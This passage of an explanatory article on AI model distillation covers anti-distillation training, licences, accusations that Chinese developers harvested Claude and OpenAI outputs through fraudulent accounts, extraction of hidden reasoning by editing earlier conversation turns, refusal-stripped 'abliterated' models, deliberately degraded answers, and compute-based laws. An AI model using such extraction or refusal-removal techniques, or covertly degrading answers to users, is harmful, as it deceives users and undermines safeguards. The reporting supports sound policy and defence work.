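A filtered teacher also can't remove knowledge that a student's base model already has, and it might make that knowledge more useful. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the company's own research found that training on a frontier model's answers can help a student reach dangerous biological or cyber abilities, even when the answers contain little about those subjects. Anthropic attributes this to the student learning to reason better in general.

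### Teachers trained to be hard to distil

Zhan and colleagues, who measured how often teachers give better scores to wrong answers, also developed a way to make a teacher easier or harder to learn from. They take a finished teacher and choose a second model to represent the likely student. They then give the teacher more reinforcement learning, which maximises:

$$J=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R_{\text{task}}(s)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\parallel\pi_T)+\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\parallel\pi_C)$$

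Here π with the subscript θ is the teacher during this training, π with *T* is the original teacher, and π with *C* is the stand-in for the student. The first part rewards good answers *s*, and the second keeps the teacher close to its original behaviour. The third part raises the teacher's reward for answers the stand-in is unlikely to produce if η is positive, or likely to produce if η is negative.

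Suppose the teacher can solve a problem correctly in two ways. The stand-in is as likely as the teacher to write the first solution, but about 3 million times less likely than the teacher to write the second. Both solutions earn the same task reward, but the second also earns about 15η, because the natural logarithm of 3 million is about 15. If η is positive, the teacher gradually moves towards correct solutions that are unfamiliar to the student.

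The researchers tested the method on mathematics, knowledge questions and following instructions. Teachers trained with a positive η kept their performance, but their students' performance collapsed. With a negative η, the students did better than students trained by ordinary fine-tuning or distillation.

The positive setting suits a company that keeps its weights private, because someone who has the teacher's weights could probably undo the change by fine-tuning the teacher to write in a more ordinary style. The company also has to guess what kind of student people will train, and the formula doesn't measure whether human readers still find the answers clear. The method doesn't separate skill from safety either, since a student that learns nothing useful also doesn't learn to refuse. A developer who wants safe descendants might prefer a teacher whose skills and refusals are both easy to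 copy, but the published tests cover only skills.

### What licences allow after release

After publishing weights, a developer can release a corrected version and delete the old one from its own page, but it can't recall earlier downloads or force anyone to update. Its remaining formal control is the licence.

| Model | Licence | Training another model on its outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Meta's community licence | Allowed, but the name of any model released this way must begin with "Llama" |
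| Gemma 3 | Google's Gemma terms | Allowed, but a student made to perform like Gemma counts as a derivative, and Google's restrictions on use apply to it |
| Gemma 4 | Apache 2.0 | Allowed, with no conditions on outputs |
| Qwen3 | Apache 2.0 | Allowed, with no conditions on outputs |
| DeepSeek-R1 | MIT | Allowed, and DeepSeek's model page mentions distillation explicitly |

Licences have become more permissive about distillation. Meta's terms for Llama 2 and the first Llama 3 models banned using their outputs to improve other language models, but Meta replaced the ban with the naming rule in July 2024. Unlike most records on Hugging Face, the Gemma 3 terms treat a distilled model as a descendant of its teacher. Google dropped this condition when it released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0.

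Even the naming rule has had a limited effect. Llama 3.1's licence requires the names of models built from it to begin with "Llama", but one such model is called DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. A developer who trains a different base model on Llama's outputs could leave the word out, and Meta could object only if it found out that Llama was the teacher. Licences can influence companies that want to stay within the law, but they are unlikely to stop someone who removes a model's refusals in order to commit a crime.

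### Accusations of covert distillation

The companies with the strongest closed models forbid customers from using the models' outputs to build competing models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*).

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading other models' answers, and uncontroversial replies to politically sensitive questions |
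| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Using software tools, coding, data analysis and understanding images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents and coordinating tools |

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It says the companies used resellers that run large networks of accounts and mix the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through IP addresses, details attached to the requests, and in some cases information from other firms. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

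The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a student learned. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are less than 1 percent of the total and less than a fifth of the number of examples it used for the R1 students. But a small, well-chosen set can change a model considerably, as it did with s1.1, the reasoning model made with only about 1,000 examples. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers in some requests, to provide rewards for reinforcement learning. A model trained on those grades doesn't imitate Claude's text, so methods that look for a teacher's writing style would probably miss the connection.

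Other accusations followed. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. In September, Anthropic described further campaigns by seven Chinese developers and called Alibaba's the largest it had measured. Some developers had bought records of other people's conversations with American models. Others had sent their users' conversations to Claude without telling the users, and some of those conversations contained names, email addresses and company data.

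The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made the broadest accusation in a joint advisory, also in September. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement".

Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies write that DeepSeek collected data between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, and they list 12 American models as sources. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. The agencies may mean later versions of R1 and V3, but both American models still came out after the stated collection period. The list for Moonshot also includes GPT-OSS-20B, which Moonshot could use without a fraudulent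 account because OpenAI published the model's weights under Apache 2.0.

These mistakes make the advisory weaker evidence about which teacher contributed to which student, though they don't show that the central accusation is false. "The core" is also a much stronger claim than saying that the companies collected a lot of data.

On September 30, OpenAI published *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, about an attempt to extract the reasoning that its models normally hide. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for this link. OpenAI told Johnson that it was withholding further information for security reasons.

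The accused companies have given few detailed answers. Johnson asked Moonshot for comment but printed no reply. DeepSeek said earlier that OpenAI's answers got into V3's training data through ordinary web pages, but that explanation covers only pretraining. It doesn't address Anthropic's later claim that DeepSeek researchers collected Claude's answers through fraudulent accounts.

### Whether these students lack safeguards

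American companies argue that covert distillation is dangerous because student models don't keep their teachers' safeguards. Anthropic wrote in February that covertly distilled models "lack necessary safeguards", and in September that Claude's safeguards "do not transfer" to students. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published in October, made the narrower claim that companies had released these models without "proportionally robust safeguards".

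The September wording is correct for protections outside Claude's weights, such as screening systems and account checks, because a student model can't acquire them by training on Claude's answers.

It is less accurate for refusals. A dataset about coding and reasoning contains few refusals by the teacher, so a student will probably learn little about refusing from it. But the student may already have refusals from its base model, and its developer can add more, as DeepSeek did for R1. Students with known teachers have lost between a few and more than half of their refusals.

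GLM-5.3 is a useful test of the February claim. Anthropic cites Zhipu as an example of a company that distilled the cyber abilities of American models. Yet GLM-5.3 had safety restrictions, since Anthropic and others removed them. They would have been just as easy to remove if Zhipu had trained the model without a teacher. The danger in this case comes from combining strong abilities with public weights, and distillation contributes by making those abilities cheaper to develop.

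A better test would give the same harmful requests to two versions of the same student model, one trained with the closed model's answers and one trained without them. Only the accused companies are likely to have both versions.

### How companies protect closed models

The campaign OpenAI described was hard to detect from any single account. On July 24 and 25, OpenAI found 16,000 prompts with a similar pattern from 4,000 users, an average of four each, according to Johnson. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by July 28, when OpenAI says it stopped the operation. The operators had got the models to reproduce hidden reasoning in a form that users could read, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or entering its databases.

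A company therefore has to look for patterns across accounts, and preferably across companies. The Frontier Model Forum notes that every common method of covert distillation also has innocent uses. A researcher and someone collecting training data might both ask a model to criticise a chain of reasoning or explain how it graded an answer. OpenAI banned the accounts, tightened its sign-up checks and fixed the flaw. It also shared information with the Forum, because other companies' models had the same weakness.

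Anthropic reported in October that new defences had cut the data harvested by distillers by about 90 to 99 percent. 许, in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, describes three kinds of defence:

- Limits on reusing Claude's reasoning. New accounts can't change the earlier parts of a conversation that contains it, which Anthropic says is a common technique for extracting reasoning.
- Classifiers that detect and block attempts to extract reasoning. Anthropic puts their rate of false alarms below 0.1 percent.
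- Higher costs for repeated attempts. Accounts that keep trying face tighter limits, and since September 24 they have had to pay for blocked requests.

Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers" is 10 to 100 times lower. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, and the figure doesn't measure how much less a student model learns. The company calls the evidence early.

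Anthropic's own experiment suggests that the loss to the student is much smaller than 90 percent. A student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8 percent. The share of the improvement lost by using summaries depends on the student's score before training. If it had started at 60 percent, for example, full reasoning would have added 20.4 points and summaries 11.8.

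The defences also affect ordinary customers. A false alarm rate of 0.1 percent would wrongly block up to 1,000 of every million legitimate requests. Anthropic acknowledges on a help page that changing earlier parts of a conversation has legitimate uses, and some developers have had to rewrite their software. On Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the restriction on such changes applies to every old or new account that uses Anthropic's programming interface.

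The company has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack. According to 许, the company gave up meaningful revenue from trillions of tokens, because distillers are paying customers. The company warned that distillers would move to other providers with weaker defences. New defences also cannot recover the millions of answers that distillers have already collected, which they can use to train as many student models as they like.

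The three US agencies also recommend that companies subtly alter responses when they suspect distillation. An altered answer is harder to detect than a refusal, so the person collecting data may not know to discard it. But a customer flagged by mistake would get worse answers and not know why.

Anthropic faced this objection in June 2026, when it added invisible safeguards to Claude Fable 5 for a different category of request. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes the company's apology, which called the safeguards "the wrong tradeoff" and promised visible ones. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, a forum post, notes that Anthropic already handled suspected distillation openly, by switching to another model and telling the user. It also argues that Anthropic's classifiers have often flagged harmless requests, which could affect safety researchers.

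Subtly altered answers could also harm people outside the dispute. If a developer trains a student model on deliberately worsened answers and then publishes the student, its users get the errors and may not know which model was the teacher.

### What hosting platforms remove

A hosting platform can act on models that their original developers no longer control. In November 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article in Transformer, reported that Hugging Face had more than 6,500 models tagged as "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" in July. These labels mean that someone has removed a model's safeguards, typically by changing its weights, so a user doesn't need a jailbreak.

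The total equals about 1 percent of the 653,042 derivatives that Wei and colleagues counted in February. It is only a rough guide to the danger, because it leaves out models whose uploaders used no such label and includes models that perhaps nobody has downloaded. It also counts a small model for writing fiction the same as a powerful one for attacking computers.

Hugging Face's policy reportedly forbids models intended to damage systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In early October, the company removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had advertised for offensive cyber operations. Other models from the same uploader stayed on the site, including a GLM-5.3 version described as refusing only 7.5 percent of harmful requests. Another person's GLM-5.3 derivative also stayed up, with a page saying that tests had shown it could write ransomware and software that records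 keystrokes.

These cases suggest that Hugging Face gives more weight to a model's advertised purpose than to what the model can do. Moderators can easily apply a rule about purpose by reading the model's page, without running the model, but such a rule gives uploaders a reason to change the description and leave the weights alone. A rule about behaviour would be harder to evade, but Hugging Face would have to test a very large number of models and decide how many refusals are enough. Some derivatives never refused anything, because they come from pretrained models without safety training.

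Removing a model makes it harder to find, which may be enough to stop casual users. But anyone who has already downloaded the file can keep using it or upload it to another site. The GLM-5.3 weights are also public, so someone else can repeat the change. The chipmaker Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face, and Stokel-Walker says the deal makes the platform's handling of these models even more of an issue.

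### Which laws reach a small student

Laws on advanced AI mostly cover models based on how much computation was used to train them. Distillation is a problem for this approach because a student model can gain much of a large model's ability with very little computation of its own. The table compares some legal thresholds with estimates for models discussed earlier.

| | Operations |
|---|---|
| Training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on its 800,000 examples | About 5 × 10²⁰ |
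| European Union's guideline for a general-purpose model | 10²³ |
| Pretraining a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights | About 8 × 10²³ |
| Pretraining DeepSeek-V3 | About 3 × 10²⁴ |
| EU threshold for presuming systemic risk | 10²⁵ |
| California's threshold for a frontier model | 10²⁶ |

The first estimate assumes three passes over examples of 5,000 tokens each. The Qwen estimate uses Alibaba's figure of 18 trillion training tokens.

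California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a frontier model, which the law defines by the amount of computation used in training. That amount includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A developer must have used, or intend to use, enough computation itself to pass the threshold, so a company that distils a frontier model into a small student doesn't inherit the teacher's total. Training DeepSeek's V3 took about one-thirtieth of the threshold, so in this case the law wouldn't cover the teacher's base model either. Most of the stricter duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

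The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 explicitly covered a student distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost of making the student was above $5 million. Its definition of distillation included training on a larger model's outputs, so it applied whether or not the student's developer had the teacher's weights. But the cost condition would have excluded most small students. The on-policy distillation of Qwen's 8-billion-weight model, for example, cost about $3,600 at $2 per GPU hour.

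Amendments then brought the act much closer to California's law, and its main duties now apply to large developers with revenue above $500 million. Those duties therefore don't cover a student model made by a small company or a hobbyist, however capable its teacher was.

The EU has much lower thresholds and more detailed rules for modified models. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model that can generate text generally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ operations. The Qwen2.5 model exceeds that threshold. Someone who modifies such a model becomes responsible for a new one only if the modification used more than a third of the original's training computation. By this estimate, DeepSeek's distillation used about 1/500 of that amount. The student could therefore be far better at mathematics than its base model without making DeepSeek the provider of a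 new general-purpose model.

The rules work differently for a student that starts from random weights, because there is no base model to modify. The EU's AI Act counts the computation used to generate machine-written training data toward a model's total, so running a teacher can count. Google's smallest Gemma 3 model has 1 billion weights and trained on 2 trillion tokens, which takes about 1.2 × 10²² operations. If a teacher with 27 billion weights processed the same text, it would have used another 1.1 × 10²³, enough to take the total past the guideline. These figures exclude the computation used to pretrain the teacher, which would make almost every student of a large model look like a frontier model if it were added.

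A law could instead classify models by what they can do. It would then cover a dangerous student however cheaply its developer made it, but regulators would need reliable tests, and developers might not know which duties applied until they had finished training. Nor would it settle who is responsible when one company made the base model, another made the teacher and a third published the student.

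The US government has mainly treated covert distillation as a national security problem. A report from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) cites a White House memorandum of April 23, 2026, that described deliberate, large-scale distillation campaigns by foreign entities, mostly in China. CNAS argues that Chinese developers keep the gains from each American model they distil, just as AI is beginning to speed up its own development. This concern is about who has the strongest models and has little to do with whether a small student model refuses harmful requests.

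### The dispute over open small models

Privacy is one of the main reasons to want small models that people can run on their own computers. Anthropic's account of covert distillation strengthens this argument, because some of the conversations used as training data came from people using ordinary third-party services. These users could not have known that a reseller or developer was keeping or forwarding their messages.

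People who run their own copy of a model also don't depend on the company that made it. A company that has downloaded the weights can keep using the same version for as long as it likes. By contrast, Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, and its new limits on reusing reasoning forced some paying customers outside China to change their software. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents large developers, also sees benefits in authorised distillation, which it says includes distilling open models under permissive licences.

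Researchers also need access to weights. The experiments that located a refusal direction or traced a preference for owls inside a model could not have been done through an ordinary chatbot service. 何 reports that Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, says most demand for models altered this way comes from legitimate research. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert, thinks publishing them carries clear risks but agrees that they help security professionals investigate flaws.

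Others think the risks outweigh the benefits. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, argues that the possible benefits don't justify releasing models without safeguards, partly because nobody can control a model after its release. George Kurtz, the head of the security company CrowdStrike, says that open-weight models are now almost as good as the best closed ones and are available "to anyone, regardless of intent, with no guardrails", as Stokel-Walker reports. Kurtz's company sells protection against cyberattacks. His phrase "no guardrails" is also more accurate for models whose refusals someone has removed than for open models in general.

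Much of the disagreement is about added risk, meaning how much more harm people can do with an open model than with the tools they already have, including closed models. Anthropic reports that suspected state-sponsored groups and criminals used Claude in cyber operations between December 2025 and August 2026. Removing every open model would not have stopped them. But Anthropic could see what these users were doing, ban their accounts and warn other companies, which the developer of a downloaded model can't do.

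Another case in the same report suggests that a closed model's safeguards can make a difference. Researchers doing high-risk work on dangerous pathogens used only Anthropic's weakest models, because its screening systems blocked such work on the stronger ones. Anthropic estimates that the researchers got limited help, mostly clerical. If an open model had been as capable as Anthropic's strongest, they could have used it instead, and the screening would have achieved little.

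By this reasoning, an open model adds risk when it can do more than the safeguards on closed models allow. Most small students are probably below that level in biology and cyberattacks today. GLM-5.3 had a 12 percent success rate in writing browser attacks. A laptop-sized student would probably do worse, but we can't infer its success rate from GLM-5.3's. Small students will become more capable as teachers improve and distillation gets cheaper, and models that people have already downloaded will keep their abilities.

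Andrew Arditi, an AI researcher, proposes looking for a middle ground between models that developers control completely and models with almost no restrictions, so that users could adapt a model without removing all its safeguards. A company could offer this through a paid service, where it can check each change. Doing so is much harder when the weights are public, because the fine-tuning software used to teach a model medical vocabulary can also remove its refusals.
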